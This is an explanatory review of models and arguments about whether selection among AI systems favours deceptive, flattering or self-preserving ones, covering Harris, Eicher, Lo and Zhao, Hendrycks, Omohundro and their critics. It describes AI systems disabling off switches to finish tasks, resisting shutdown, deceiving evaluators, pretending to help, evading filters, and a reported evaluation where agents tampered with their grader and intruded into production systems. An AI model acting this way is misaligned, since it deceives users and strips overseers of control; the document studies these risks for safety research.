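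Fitness rises in this example because every program offers a better successor half the time, which the general model does not require. If each program proposes only one successor, people can only fund it or refuse to, and fitness can follow any sequence, including one that shrinks towards zero. Harris admits that it would be odd for an AI to design successors worse than itself, but adds that a temporary loss of fitness might be necessary for later success.

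### Keeping what works

Harris finds that a fairly natural condition is too weak to guarantee improvement. Suppose every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a successor no less fit than itself. The long-run geometric mean of fitness is then at least η times the highest fitness that the programs can reach. If η is 10%, this lower bound is only a tenth of the maximum, and average fitness can keep rising and falling above it forever.

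The stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, is that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value it can reach, and nearly all running programs end up close to that value. This works because a good design can no longer disappear through its descendants' bad choices. Its locked copies keep multiplying at the same rate until something fitter overtakes them, and then the fitter design's locked copies do the same.

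Locked copies also take over the population. Fitness is guaranteed to improve, but by the time it has converged, almost none of the running systems still redesign themselves.

Real developers meet this condition only partly. They save old versions of their models, but locking also requires them to keep running those versions with the same resources per copy as before, and companies retire old models when better ones arrive. A program's fitness in Harris's model depends only on the program, whereas in a market it also depends on the competition, so an AI system that was excellent three years ago may have hardly any users today.

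If fitness has no upper limit, locking does not have the same effect. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values from time to time, but Harris constructs a case in which a large part of the population repeatedly has zero fitness. Each new program on the main line is so much fitter than everything before it that its successors, good and bad, vastly outnumber the locked copies of earlier designs.

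### Deception and rare disasters

Harris's most important result for the question of selfishness concerns deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading its evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently, a deceptive system is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and limited fitness, evolution then drives both parts to their highest possible values. For example, if capability can contribute up to 1.0 and deception up to 0.3, a population that converges to the maximum of 1.3 must be fully capable and fully deceptive.

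The size of the advantage that deception gives affects how long the population takes to reach its end state, but not what that state is. By the odds formula, a deceptive trait with a 1% advantage needs 462 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, compared with 48 generations for a 10% advantage. The slower spread gives people many more chances to intervene.

This result assumes that deception raises fitness. If evaluators catch deceivers often enough that deception lowers fitness on balance, the same mathematics predicts that deception will decline. The direction of change doesn't depend on locking, because the selection term in the Price equation is positive whenever deceivers leave more successors. Locking makes the population go all the way to the maximum.

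Harris also asks what happens to people's interests when fitness is only loosely related to usefulness. Suppose the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness changes smoothly and stays within upper and lower limits. Then, under locking and limited fitness, the expected usefulness of the population converges to the average usefulness of programs with maximum fitness, which could be high or low. For example, if programs that flatter people are copied more, the population's expected usefulness converges to that of the programs that flatter best.

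If the harm a system can do has no limit, even convergence to a good level of fitness does not protect against it. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 systems each do one unit of good and the other does 100,000 units of harm. The average is then about minus nine, although nearly every system does good. In Harris's more extreme version, each program's utility is the logarithm of its fitness, so a program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity, and any chance of such a program makes the population's expected value minus infinity. In the model, people respond to a bad program by giving its descendants no resources. This prevents a second generation but happens only after the program itself has run.

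### Systems that interact and evaluators that respond

Harris calls the model extremely simplified and notes that its AI systems don't communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what they observe of each other or of people. The tree also rules out merging and partial reuse of code, both of which are already common.

If systems could copy from one another, this would weaken the results about lineages more than it would weaken the worry about deception. Harris shows that a lineage grows by exactly the average fitness of its members, but no such rule applies to a trait that can enter a lineage from outside. A deceptive technique could outlive the lineage it began in, but a safety fix could too, so leaving copying out of the model doesn't clearly favour pessimists or optimists.

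Harris's model also leaves out direct changes to designs, which makes it too pessimistic. People in the model can only choose how much of each design to run, whereas real developers also retrain AI models and rewrite their instructions. The correction term in the example at the start represents these changes. Harris's assumption might fit a future in which AI systems build their successors unaided, but it doesn't fit a company that spends months on a new model's behaviour before releasing it.

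The most doubtful assumption is that nobody adapts. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) relaxes part of it. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value, which may be good or bad for the world. The scores determine which models reproduce, and the true values have no direct effect. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well and does harm. When scores and values were unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from about a quarter to 35%. When they matched perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. Stricter selection for high scores mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on how many deceptive beliefs remained.

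In another version of the simulation, 10% of the beliefs came from a cluster that was mostly harmful and high-scoring, and deceptive beliefs ended up at about 32%. The final count also includes harmful beliefs from other clusters, so the rise was smaller than those two figures suggest. Eicher then let the evaluators respond. Deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when evaluators got better at judging true value, the tests kept changing, and models could mutate. These results support Harris's conclusion when evaluators are fixed, but show that the outcome isn't inevitable. However, real models might react to the tests deliberately, which the simulated ones don't do.

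*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to what Cowen asked for, because people in its model reward some systems and not others. An AI system can spend part of its resources on a service to people or use everything for its own replication. People try to reward the helpful systems but sometimes pick the wrong ones. Helpful systems completely displace selfish ones if the reward, multiplied by the difference between a helpful system's chance of getting it and a selfish system's chance, is at least as large as the share of resources that helping uses. If helping uses 5% of a system's resources and people judge correctly 80% of the time, the two chances are 80% and 20%, and the reward has to be at least 8.3%. If people judge correctly only 60% of the time, it has to be at least 25%, and if they are right only half the time, no reward is large enough.

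Some helpfulness can survive without any regular reward. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail together, and helping acts as insurance because people may restore the helpful ones first. In an example using the formula from Lo and Zhao, a failure happens in 2% of generations and helping reduces a system's fitness by 5%. Even if people always judge correctly which systems are helpful and the systems cannot restore themselves, selection favours systems that help only 40% of the time. If people judge correctly less than about 78% of the time, it favours systems that never help. Helping offers less protection as AI systems get better at recovering on their own.

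Severe penalties for selfishness can favour systems that only pretend to help. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under a penalty that reduces the successors of any system judged selfish. The first type is openly selfish, and the second really helps, which reduces its successors by 10%. The third is selfish but loses 15% by making itself look helpful, and the fourth loses 20% by replicating where people have no control. Evaluators misjudge the first two types 10% of the time. With these numbers, the helpful type leaves the most successors only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range the openly selfish type leaves more, and above it the pretenders do, because the penalty falls on helpful systems that evaluators misjudge but never on pretenders.

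The upper limit comes entirely from the assumption that pretenders always fool the evaluators. If evaluators caught pretenders just 10% of the time, no more often than they wrongly punish helpful systems, pretending would lose to helping whatever the penalty, because it puts a system at a greater disadvantage than helping does. So the example is better evidence for improving detection than for punishing selfish systems less.

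Together these models meet about half of Cowen's demand. Harris includes the first of Cowen's two points, that people copy the systems that please them, and shows what goes wrong when the systems that please people aren't the useful ones. But Harris uses a single fitness function to represent all of humanity, whereas Cowen wanted many people choosing for themselves, some of whom might prefer ruthless agents. Harris also leaves out contracts. Lo and Zhao's conditional rewards are a simple kind of contract, although their AI systems don't bargain or respond to incentives as an employee would, and those that happen to suit the contract just leave more successors. Cowen also challenged Hendrycks to justify a probability of doom above 80%. None of these models yields a probability, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates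 of the quantities involved.

### Copying by objective criteria

Harris tentatively proposes limiting how much fitness any system can have and basing copying on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. A limit on fitness is one of the conditions for convergence, and developers could impose this limit by capping the computing power that any system's descendants receive. With objective criteria, systems would gain no advantage from misleading human evaluators, whose opinions would no longer affect which systems spread.

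This would remove one pressure towards deception without creating any pressure towards honesty. A system that passed the computational task would spread equally well whether or not it lied to people, so deceptive habits could persist or become more common by chance. They could also spread along with capability if the two traits were correlated, so that selecting for one also changed the other. Harris's model excludes this by assuming that capability and deception evolve independently. Selecting against deception requires measuring it, and it is hard to see how to do that for an unfamiliar system without human judgement.

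Objective tests can also fail. Harris accepts that systems may exploit flaws in an automated test, and an experiment with AI agents in a market, discussed later, shows that objective criteria can misfire in practice. Eicher's simulation has no human evaluators to flatter, only scores that track true value imperfectly, yet harmful beliefs still get past the test and spread, doing the same harm as if they had got past a person.

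In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, selection can eventually repair the damage from a faulty standard, because a lineage that already behaves correctly does better in the real environment and slowly outgrows the systems that followed the standard. The repair is slowest when the standard is nearly right, because the correct lineage's advantage is then very small. It also works only if the real environment rewards the behaviour people want. If it rewards selfish behaviour, the same process will undo a good standard.

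The proposal does not solve the problem of rare disasters. Limiting a system's fitness limits how widely it spreads, but a single copy can still do as much harm. Developers would still need to test dangerous systems before running them at scale, and a purely objective rule for copying would help at that stage only if the test already measures the danger.

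## Why competition might favour self-interested systems

The mathematical models show how quickly deception would spread if it helped systems get copied, but not why it would help. Hendrycks's reasons for thinking it would help come mostly from what companies, armies and their customers reward.

### What buyers and rivals reward

Two companies might give the same job to AI agents, with one telling its agent not to break the law and the other telling its agent not to get caught breaking it. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better, even if it seldom breaks the law, because it has every option the first has and a few more.

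Suppose an illegal shortcut earns an extra $50, the authorities notice one case in ten, and the fine is $400. The fine costs $40 on average, so the shortcut is profitable. If the fine were $600, it would cost $60 on average, and an agent that compared this with the gain would obey the law and do as well as a rival that always obeys it. Being free to break the law can't hurt such an agent unless somebody reacts to that freedom, but customers may well react. If allowing the agent to break the law raises profit per customer by 2% and drives away 5% of customers, the company's profit falls by about 3%. So the argument that competition favours self-interested systems is most convincing where customers can't see how an agent behaves, or don't mind because the harm falls on someone else.

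A system can also gain as much by appearing useful as by being useful. Developers reward models for answers that people judge to be true, so when people are wrong, training rewards the false answer they expected. A model can gain by leaving out important but inconvenient facts. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a report on the PNAS article by Müller and colleagues, adds that current language models can exploit people's desire for affection and attention. How much this matters depends on how soon users find out. A program that only appears to fix a crash will lose its users when the software crashes again, but users may not discover bad pension advice for thirty years.

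Hendrycks's third example compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so tied into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. Suppose owners switch off 20% of the first kind and 5% of the second every year. After ten years, 11% of the first kind and 60% of the second are still running, although nobody preferred the second kind and neither kind tried to survive. Boudry accepts this logic for pests and viruses, and notes in Quillette that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But survival is only part of fitness. A buyer who has struggled to get rid of one system may choose an easier one next time, which would reduce sales of the second kind even though it lasts longer.

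Owners also have a reason to give their agents power, because an agent with a bank account and authority over other agents can do more for its owner. Hendrycks expects some agents to persuade people to give them more freedom, or to argue that an easily accessible off switch makes them unreliable.

Accuracy and efficiency also help AI systems spread, so listing harmful traits that do the same doesn't show that those traits are gaining. Hendrycks's evidence that they are is historical. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The systems that replaced programs like it learn for themselves, and even their makers don't fully understand them. Competition made developers give up transparency for performance. That makes selfish behaviour harder to notice, but it isn't evidence that developers chose selfish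 systems.

A later restatement, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), accepts that people would at first select cooperative AI systems. It predicts that people would lose control of this selection once AI systems ran most processes and dealt mainly with one another. The argument therefore depends on that loss of control, which the critics dispute.

Hendrycks (2024) also argues in *Introduction to ML Safety* that a population of mostly altruistic agents would be unstable, because selfish agents could exploit it immediately. That is true in many models, but the selfish agents need not take over completely. In the biologist John Maynard Smith's hawk-dove game, hawks fight over food and doves share it or back down. If the food is worth 2 and losing a fight costs 4, hawks spread through a population of doves until they make up half of it. Beyond that point they meet each other so often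 that they do worse than doves.

### When cooperation pays

Natural selection has also produced a good deal of cooperation, and biologists have worked out when it does so. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms of cooperation and concludes that they are unlikely to protect people from AI systems that far surpass humans.

**Kin selection.** A gene can spread by making animals help relatives who carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

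rb > c

Here c is how many fewer offspring the helper has as a result of helping, b is how many more the relative has, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the relative is than an average member of the population to carry the gene. Suppose the helper has one fewer offspring and the relative has three more. For a full sibling, r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5. This is greater than c, which is 1, so selection favours helping. For a cousin, r is 1/8 and rb is 0.375, so selection doesn't favour helping.

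Hendrycks argues that people and AI systems aren't kin, so kin selection would make AI systems favour one another. Kin selection favours helping when the ratio of cost to benefit is below r, the relatedness between helper and recipient. His paper says the ratio must exceed r, but his conclusion still holds. A person carries no copy of an AI system's code, so r is zero, and no benefit to people is large enough for kin selection to favour an AI system making a sacrifice to help them. But two copies of the same model can have an r close to 1 if most of their competitors are different, so selection could favour one copy shutting down to keep two others running. If every competitor were a copy of the same model, r would be zero, since helping one copy rather than another wouldn't make the model any more common.

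**Direct reciprocity.** A vampire bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Such help can pay if the animals meet again and the favour comes back. Let w be the chance of another meeting after each one, and suppose the partner helps until it is let down. Helping every time earns b − c per meeting, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total, while taking the partner's help once and giving nothing earns b. Helping is better when

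wb > c.

Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, and a partner who is cheated stops helping. Steady helping then beats cheating only if the chance of meeting again after each encounter is above 20%. At 50%, steady helping yields an average total of 8, compared with 5 for cheating.

Hendrycks's objection concerns b, the benefit of being helped in return. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer them, and AI systems far more capable than people might have just as little to gain from cooperating with us. If an AI system loses 1 unit by helping a person and the person's help in return is worth at most 0.9, no number of future meetings makes helping worthwhile.

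AI systems need people to supply chips and electricity and to make repairs, but Lo and Zhao show that this dependence isn't enough to make competition favour systems that help people, although Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they depend on us. If an AI system improves public health, people may grow richer and run more AI, but they may run its competitors. The system gains an advantage only if people direct their rewards towards the systems that helped.

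When they do, people don't have to be kin. Lo and Zhao's condition for regular rewards has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in picking out helpful systems in place of relatedness. Meeting this condition is enough even if AI systems can recover from failures without people. This is a serious answer to Hendrycks because what matters is whether people still control something worth earning, and they might control land, energy or money long after AI systems outperform them at every task.

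If people only restore systems after failures, the protection is much weaker. In Lo and Zhao's earlier example of rare shared failures, selection stops favouring any help once AI systems' capacity to restore themselves reaches about 41% of people's capacity, even if people always judge correctly who helped. If people judge correctly 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 23%. The incentive to help can therefore vanish well before AI systems are independent. People may also stop choosing carefully, since checking AI systems takes effort and those who never check share the benefit.

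In **indirect reciprocity**, third parties reward the helper if they know of its good reputation. If q is the chance that they know, b the reward and c what the helper gives up, the helper gains on average when qb > c. If the helper gives up 1 and the reward is 5, a q of 30% is enough but 10% isn't.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave people out, again because people would have little to give. For now, people are the customers, and a bad reputation loses sales. But reputations can be false, and a good one protects people only if it is harder to fake than to earn. Suppose 60% of customers trust a helpful system and 50% trust a deceptive one. Helping then raises the chance of a reward by only 10 percentage points, which is too little to make helping worthwhile at these prices.

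Group selection can favour cooperation because cooperative groups may grow faster than selfish ones. Suppose two groups have 100 agents each, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. Each agent leaves one successor plus the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.1 if it cooperates. In the more cooperative group, cooperators leave 1.7 successors each and selfish agents leave 1.8. In the other group, they leave 1.1 and 1.2. Selfish agents do better in both groups, but cooperators still rise from 50% to 54.5% of the whole population because the more cooperative group grows to 172 agents and the other to only 118.

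This depends on the groups starting with different numbers of cooperators. If both had started with 50, the cooperators' overall share would have fallen to 48.3%. Selfish agents also gain share inside each group, so the effect tends to fade unless new groups keep forming in which cooperators are again concentrated.

Hendrycks argues that groups of people and AI systems would eventually lose to groups of AI systems alone, comparing a mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers. Group selection can also make members hostile to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which help their own troop and attack others. Both points are reasonable, but the first assumes that people will hinder a group more than they help it. Today's competing groups are companies, nearly all of which include people, and banks and courts expect to deal with people. That gives mixed groups an advantage even where the people add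 little skill.

**Trade.** People can't trade if they have nothing to offer, but an economist would object that someone who is worse at everything can still have something to sell. Suppose an AI system can write 100 pages of analysis or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one page or make one repair. In the time it takes to make a repair, the AI system could write ten pages. If it gives the person five pages to make the repair instead, it ends up five pages ahead, and the person gets five pages for an hour in which they could have written one.

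This is the theory of comparative advantage. It shows that superior ability alone doesn't end trade, but it doesn't guarantee that people can earn enough from trade to live on. In the example, the AI system takes six minutes to make a repair. If keeping a person alive for an hour uses resources that could run the AI system for ten minutes, whoever controls those resources gets more repairs by running the AI system. Trade also requires that taking things by force leave the taker worse off than buying them, so it protects people only as long as somebody can enforce their property rights.

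**Moral reasoning.** Hendrycks points out that relying on wiser AI systems to be more moral requires three premises: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people if AI systems act on them, and AI systems that know them will follow them. Even if each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only 34%. The second premise could fail if, for example, an AI system concluded that it should maximise total pleasure and replaced people with machines that feel more pleasure for the same energy.

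The 34% isn't a forecast of how often AI systems will behave well, because they might pick up decent habits from their training without discovering any moral truth. Competition is the larger problem. If moral restraint loses an AI system users or resources, less scrupulous rivals will spread faster, however good the restrained system's reasoning is.

Hendrycks is more hopeful about incentives, built-in consciences and alliances of cooperators that restrain exploiters. People would need to set up all three before they lose control.

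### Self-preservation without rivals

Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on competition. Boudry and Friederich set it aside as a separate line of reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?*, so their objections to Hendrycks don't address it.

Suppose an agent has to finish a report by Friday. It has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first, so its overall chance is 72%. Disabling the off switch would remove that risk but take time, leaving it with an 85% chance of finishing. An agent that chooses the action most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, even though the calculation includes no value for survival itself and no other agents.

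It assumes that the agent has a goal that depends on the future, knows that someone could switch it off, can prevent this, and chooses actions by their predicted results. If the risk of being switched off were below about 5.6%, disabling the switch wouldn't be worth the time. It also wouldn't be worth it if developers had given the agent a strong enough reason to leave the switch alone. Omohundro's prediction allows for this exception.

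Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that people use the word "goal" both for the lasting drives of evolved animals, which are tied to a sense of self, and for the narrow targets of AI systems, which depend on the situation. Boudry adds that a language model does nothing unless someone asks it something. That fairly describes an idle chatbot, but the agent with the report needs only a task long enough for a shutdown to interfere with it, not a lasting drive.

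Agents with narrow tasks can also do alarming things. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI that Lo and Zhao describe, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Their behaviour looks more like an effort to score well than a wish to survive.

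Chess programs are a better example for the sceptics, because they became far stronger than any person, under constant competition, without trying to gain power or avoid being switched off. Hendrycks recounts that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could beat typical human players after two hours and could soon have beaten Deep Blue easily. Boudry's essay *The Selfish Machine* argues more generally that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

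Chess programs show that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate, but they are a poor test of Omohundro's and Hendrycks's arguments. An ordinary chess program can only choose among legal moves, and its calculations don't include its own off switch or the company that might replace it. Omohundro's imagined chess robot takes the switch into account and can interfere with it. Competition among chess programs also mostly rewarded winning games under fixed rules, and misleading its owner would not have helped a program win. Agents that handle email, money and computer accounts have many more options.

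### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Selection needs a population but no intelligence. Instrumental convergence can occur in a single system, but that system has to understand its situation.

An AI agent might resist being switched off because selection favoured resistance in its predecessors, or because it reasoned that staying on would help it achieve its goal. Records of which systems the agent descended from would help to show which explanation is right. If selection was responsible, resistance should be concentrated in the lineages that spread fastest, whereas an agent that reasoned from its goal could be newly built, with predecessors that never resisted.

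Researchers could also test whether an agent still resists shutdown when shutdown no longer interferes with its task, for example because another system will finish the report. An agent that reasons from its goal should stop resisting, but an inherited habit might continue, much as people still crave sugar when they have plenty of food. The test isn't perfect, since evolution can also produce habits that switch on only in suitable conditions. If a weak model resisted shutdown without any sign of understanding what shutdown means, that would be hard to explain by instrumental convergence.

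Training is a third possible cause. A developer who rewards answers that look good may teach a model to mislead people, even without competing lineages. A model may also imitate the frightened machines in stories it was trained on. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to compare the behaviour before and after the relevant training and know what the training data contained.

Boudry uses a stricter test for deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns understands nothing, but Boudry counts this as deception because the moth's genes spread when the patterns work. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, since its future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That is an empirical claim. If developers keep the models that users like, and some users like a model because it misled them, then misleading users helps a model survive. Sales and release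 records could show whether this effect is strong enough to matter.

The two processes can also work together. Some agents might decide through reasoning to avoid shutdown, and so survive longer. Developers might then copy them more often, and their successors could inherit the behaviour as a habit even if given different goals.

### Harm without selfishness

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is a problem for this argument because it is broad enough to include an AI that takes over someone's job. Boudry and Friederich explain how using the word so broadly can mislead. Dog breeders favour genes for tameness, which are "selfish" in the technical sense that they spread, but the dogs that carry them aren't selfish. Code could likewise spread because it makes an AI system obedient, so knowing that code competes to be copied isn't enough to predict how the resulting system will behave.

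*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive and eager to please, the opposite of selfish. It warns that such AI will confirm people in unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also expects flattery. If flattery makes a model popular but leaves its users worse off, it fits the definition of selfishness, even though the model isn't trying to dominate anyone. Both sides therefore expect flattery to spread, but they disagree about whether hiding information and resisting control will spread too.

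Ramsey and Tao argue in *Philosophy of Science* (2026) that selfishness isn't what makes evolving AI dangerous. An example from the history of life supports this view. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began releasing oxygen, a waste product of the way they fed that was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. They would have multiplied just as well if the oxygen had been harmless, so poisoning other microbes wasn't what made them successful.

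The cyanobacteria were still selfish in the broad sense that they spread at others' expense. In a narrower sense, behaviour is selfish only if the harm to others helps it spread, as when a lion kills a rival's cubs. The narrower sense is more useful for predicting deception, because it requires a reason why deceiving people would help a system spread. But it leaves out side effects, such as a very successful AI system using up electricity and land that others need. Developers who tested only for lying and resistance to shutdown would miss that kind of harm.

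## Whether people are breeding AI systems or losing control of their selection

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks with cases like dogs, which have undergone selection for thousands of years and are mostly gentle with people. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but dogs meet them too, so we can't use the conditions to predict whether evolution will produce something more like a wolf or a spaniel. They think this depends on who decides which individuals reproduce, and on what those people want.

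Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense covers every process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding. The narrow sense covers only blind selection, where nobody chooses. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI development fits the broad sense but then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of the narrow one. An appendix to Hendrycks's paper sets the distinction aside because it matters little to biological theory. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) takes the same view, noting that preference and choice play a key role in many cases of natural selection, as when a peahen picks a mate. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but argue that knowing whether people bred an animal, and for what, helps predict how it will behave, such as whether it will bite.

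### More and less Darwinian populations

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a population evolves by natural selection with a set of scales. A population's positions on these scales define a point in what he calls a Darwinian space. *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (O'Connor, 2012) lists five scales. Populations that score high on all of them are paradigm cases, able to evolve new and useful structures, and others are marginal. The last column of the table roughly places current AI systems on these scales.

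| Scale | A population scores high if | If the score is very low | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | Offspring closely resemble their parents | Improvements disappear faster than they build up | High for agents that edit their own files, uncertain for new models |
| Amount of variation | Individuals differ in many ways | Selection has little to work on | High, because users adapt systems to many purposes |
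| Competition | One individual's reproduction reduces another's | Variants can spread without holding each other back | High among products that want the same customers |
| Smoothness | Small changes make small differences to fitness | Gradual change can't reach the best designs | Mixed, since one wrong line of code can break an agent |
| Dependence on own traits | Success comes from an individual's traits, not from luck or location | Change is mostly random drift | Mixed, since a mediocre assistant can spread by coming with a popular phone |

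Populations can move within this space. The single-celled ancestors of animals competed with one another to reproduce. In an animal's body, only cells in the line that produces eggs or sperm can have descendants in the next generation, so a skin cell's fate depends on where it is and hardly at all on its merits. Godfrey-Smith calls this change de-Darwinizing. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) point out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that cancer is the exception, because cancerous cells start competing again. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later applied the idea to human culture, which people increasingly steer on purpose, and Boudry and Friederich extend it to AI.

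Boudry and Friederich add other differences between AI development and Darwinian evolution. AI developers borrow from their rivals, which mixes the lineages. New systems may come from large leaps instead of small modifications. Most importantly, designers partly understand what a change will do, and they guide both the changes and the choice among them. Boudry and Friederich consider evolution less Darwinian the more it is driven by intelligent planning.

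Borrowing gives little reassurance, because bacteria swap genes all the time and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Godfrey-Smith wrote in a 2007 article that selection can still happen when changes are directed, though it may explain less. Large leaps make it harder for selfishness to build up gradually, since a redesign could wipe out a trait that took ten generations to spread, but a redesign could also introduce a bad trait all at once.

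A kennel of pedigree dogs would score high on all five of Godfrey-Smith's scales. The puppies resemble their parents, differ from one another and compete for a few places as breeding stock. They win those places through their own traits, and a slightly calmer puppy has a slightly better chance. A population can therefore score as thoroughly Darwinian while becoming tamer. The dogs become tamer because the breeder selects for calmness, and none of the five scales measures the breeder's aim, though Godfrey-Smith called the list "obviously incomplete".

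O'Connor also doubts that a single score can capture any of these properties. For example, two populations could have the same average smoothness but evolve quite differently, if small changes always make a moderate difference in one, while in the other they make no difference half the time and a huge difference the other half. AI agents may resemble the second population, because rewording their notes often changes nothing while editing their code can stop them working. The scales are useful for seeing how AI might differ from animals, but they can't measure how safe AI is.

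### Domestication without tameness

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control have gone feral. The equivalent for AI is the ecosystem scenario.

Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other language models. Developers who use an evolutionary search can likewise stop it or throw away the results. Boudry and Friederich expect systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking to have fewer successors, because developers will try to weed them out.

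They say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because the result depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Breeders don't always know what they are selecting for, however. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a chosen result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. Developers select methodically when they reject a model for lying. When users keep going back to an assistant that agrees with them, they are selecting unconsciously, and perhaps none of them wants assistants in general to become more flattering. Boudry and Friederich's appeal to foresight fits developers much better than users.

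They do consider whether market competition could produce dangerous AI that nobody intended, and respond with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and failures are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

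These comparisons have limits, some of which Boudry and Friederich discuss. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but general-purpose AI can go wrong in far more ways. Engineers also understand reactors better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that neither difference would give selfish systems an advantage, and that plant and animal breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding heredity. They mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. Those potatoes could hurt people even though they had not gone feral and nobody had selected for poison. The airline comparison has a further limit, because a plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, while the harm from an AI system may be hard to see or may fall on strangers.

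Foresight can also fail to prevent harm when rivals pressure each other into taking risks. Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. The leaders might accept the risk even though none of them wants it. They would still be breeders in Boudry and Friederich's sense and would know exactly what they were selecting.

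Boudry and Friederich extend their argument to AI systems that design their own successors. Such systems would plan ahead, so selection would be no more blind than it is under human control. This is much less reassuring than the argument about dogs, because people breed gentle dogs to live with, while an AI system would choose successors by its own criteria. Its foresight would help it meet those criteria whether or not they suited people. Hendrycks suggests that groups of cooperative AI systems could domesticate selfish ones, but warns that such a group might collude against people.

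### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues distinguish between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios much as Boudry and Friederich do. According to The Brighter Side of News, they consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. But in their April 2026 article, they also argue that the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Boudry responded in an essay and then condensed it into a letter to PNAS, which published the letter in July with a reply from Müller and colleagues.

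One objection to the breeding comparison is that AI has many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that most dog breeds and crop varieties came from thousands of people who never coordinated. Those people produced different breeds because they wanted different traits, so having many breeders should make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

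Having a variety of breeders helps only where they want different things. One group of users may want jokes and another tax advice, but both may prefer a system that sounds confident when it is guessing, and that trait could spread in both groups. Having many breeders also makes it hard to withdraw a bad variant. If each of 200 developers has an independent 1% chance of keeping a deceptive model, there is an 87% chance that at least one keeps it. The model would still need to attract users to spread.

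Selection also continues after a company releases a model. Müller and colleagues note that even if the company chose the model for its docility, platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and attackers may favour versions that are good at attacking. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. He argues that the harm comes from people who want profit, and that calling the product selfish draws attention away from them. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating chemical. Boudry considers this a misleading way to describe growers giving customers what they wanted.

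The distinction matters in practice because governments can fine or prosecute people who choose harmful traits. Filter evasion is a harder case for Boudry because the same system can be bred by one person and be a pest to another. A spammer who keeps whichever variants get through a filter is a breeder, but the people running the filter face a system that gets better at escaping their control every round, as pests do when farmers spray them.

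Müller and colleagues' main objection is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which closes "the very gap that enables human control". Farmers, by contrast, select cows for milk and maize for size, and these traits don help either one escape. Boudry replies that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to escape, and cites chess programs as an example. Chess programs are a weak test, though, because they have so few possible actions.

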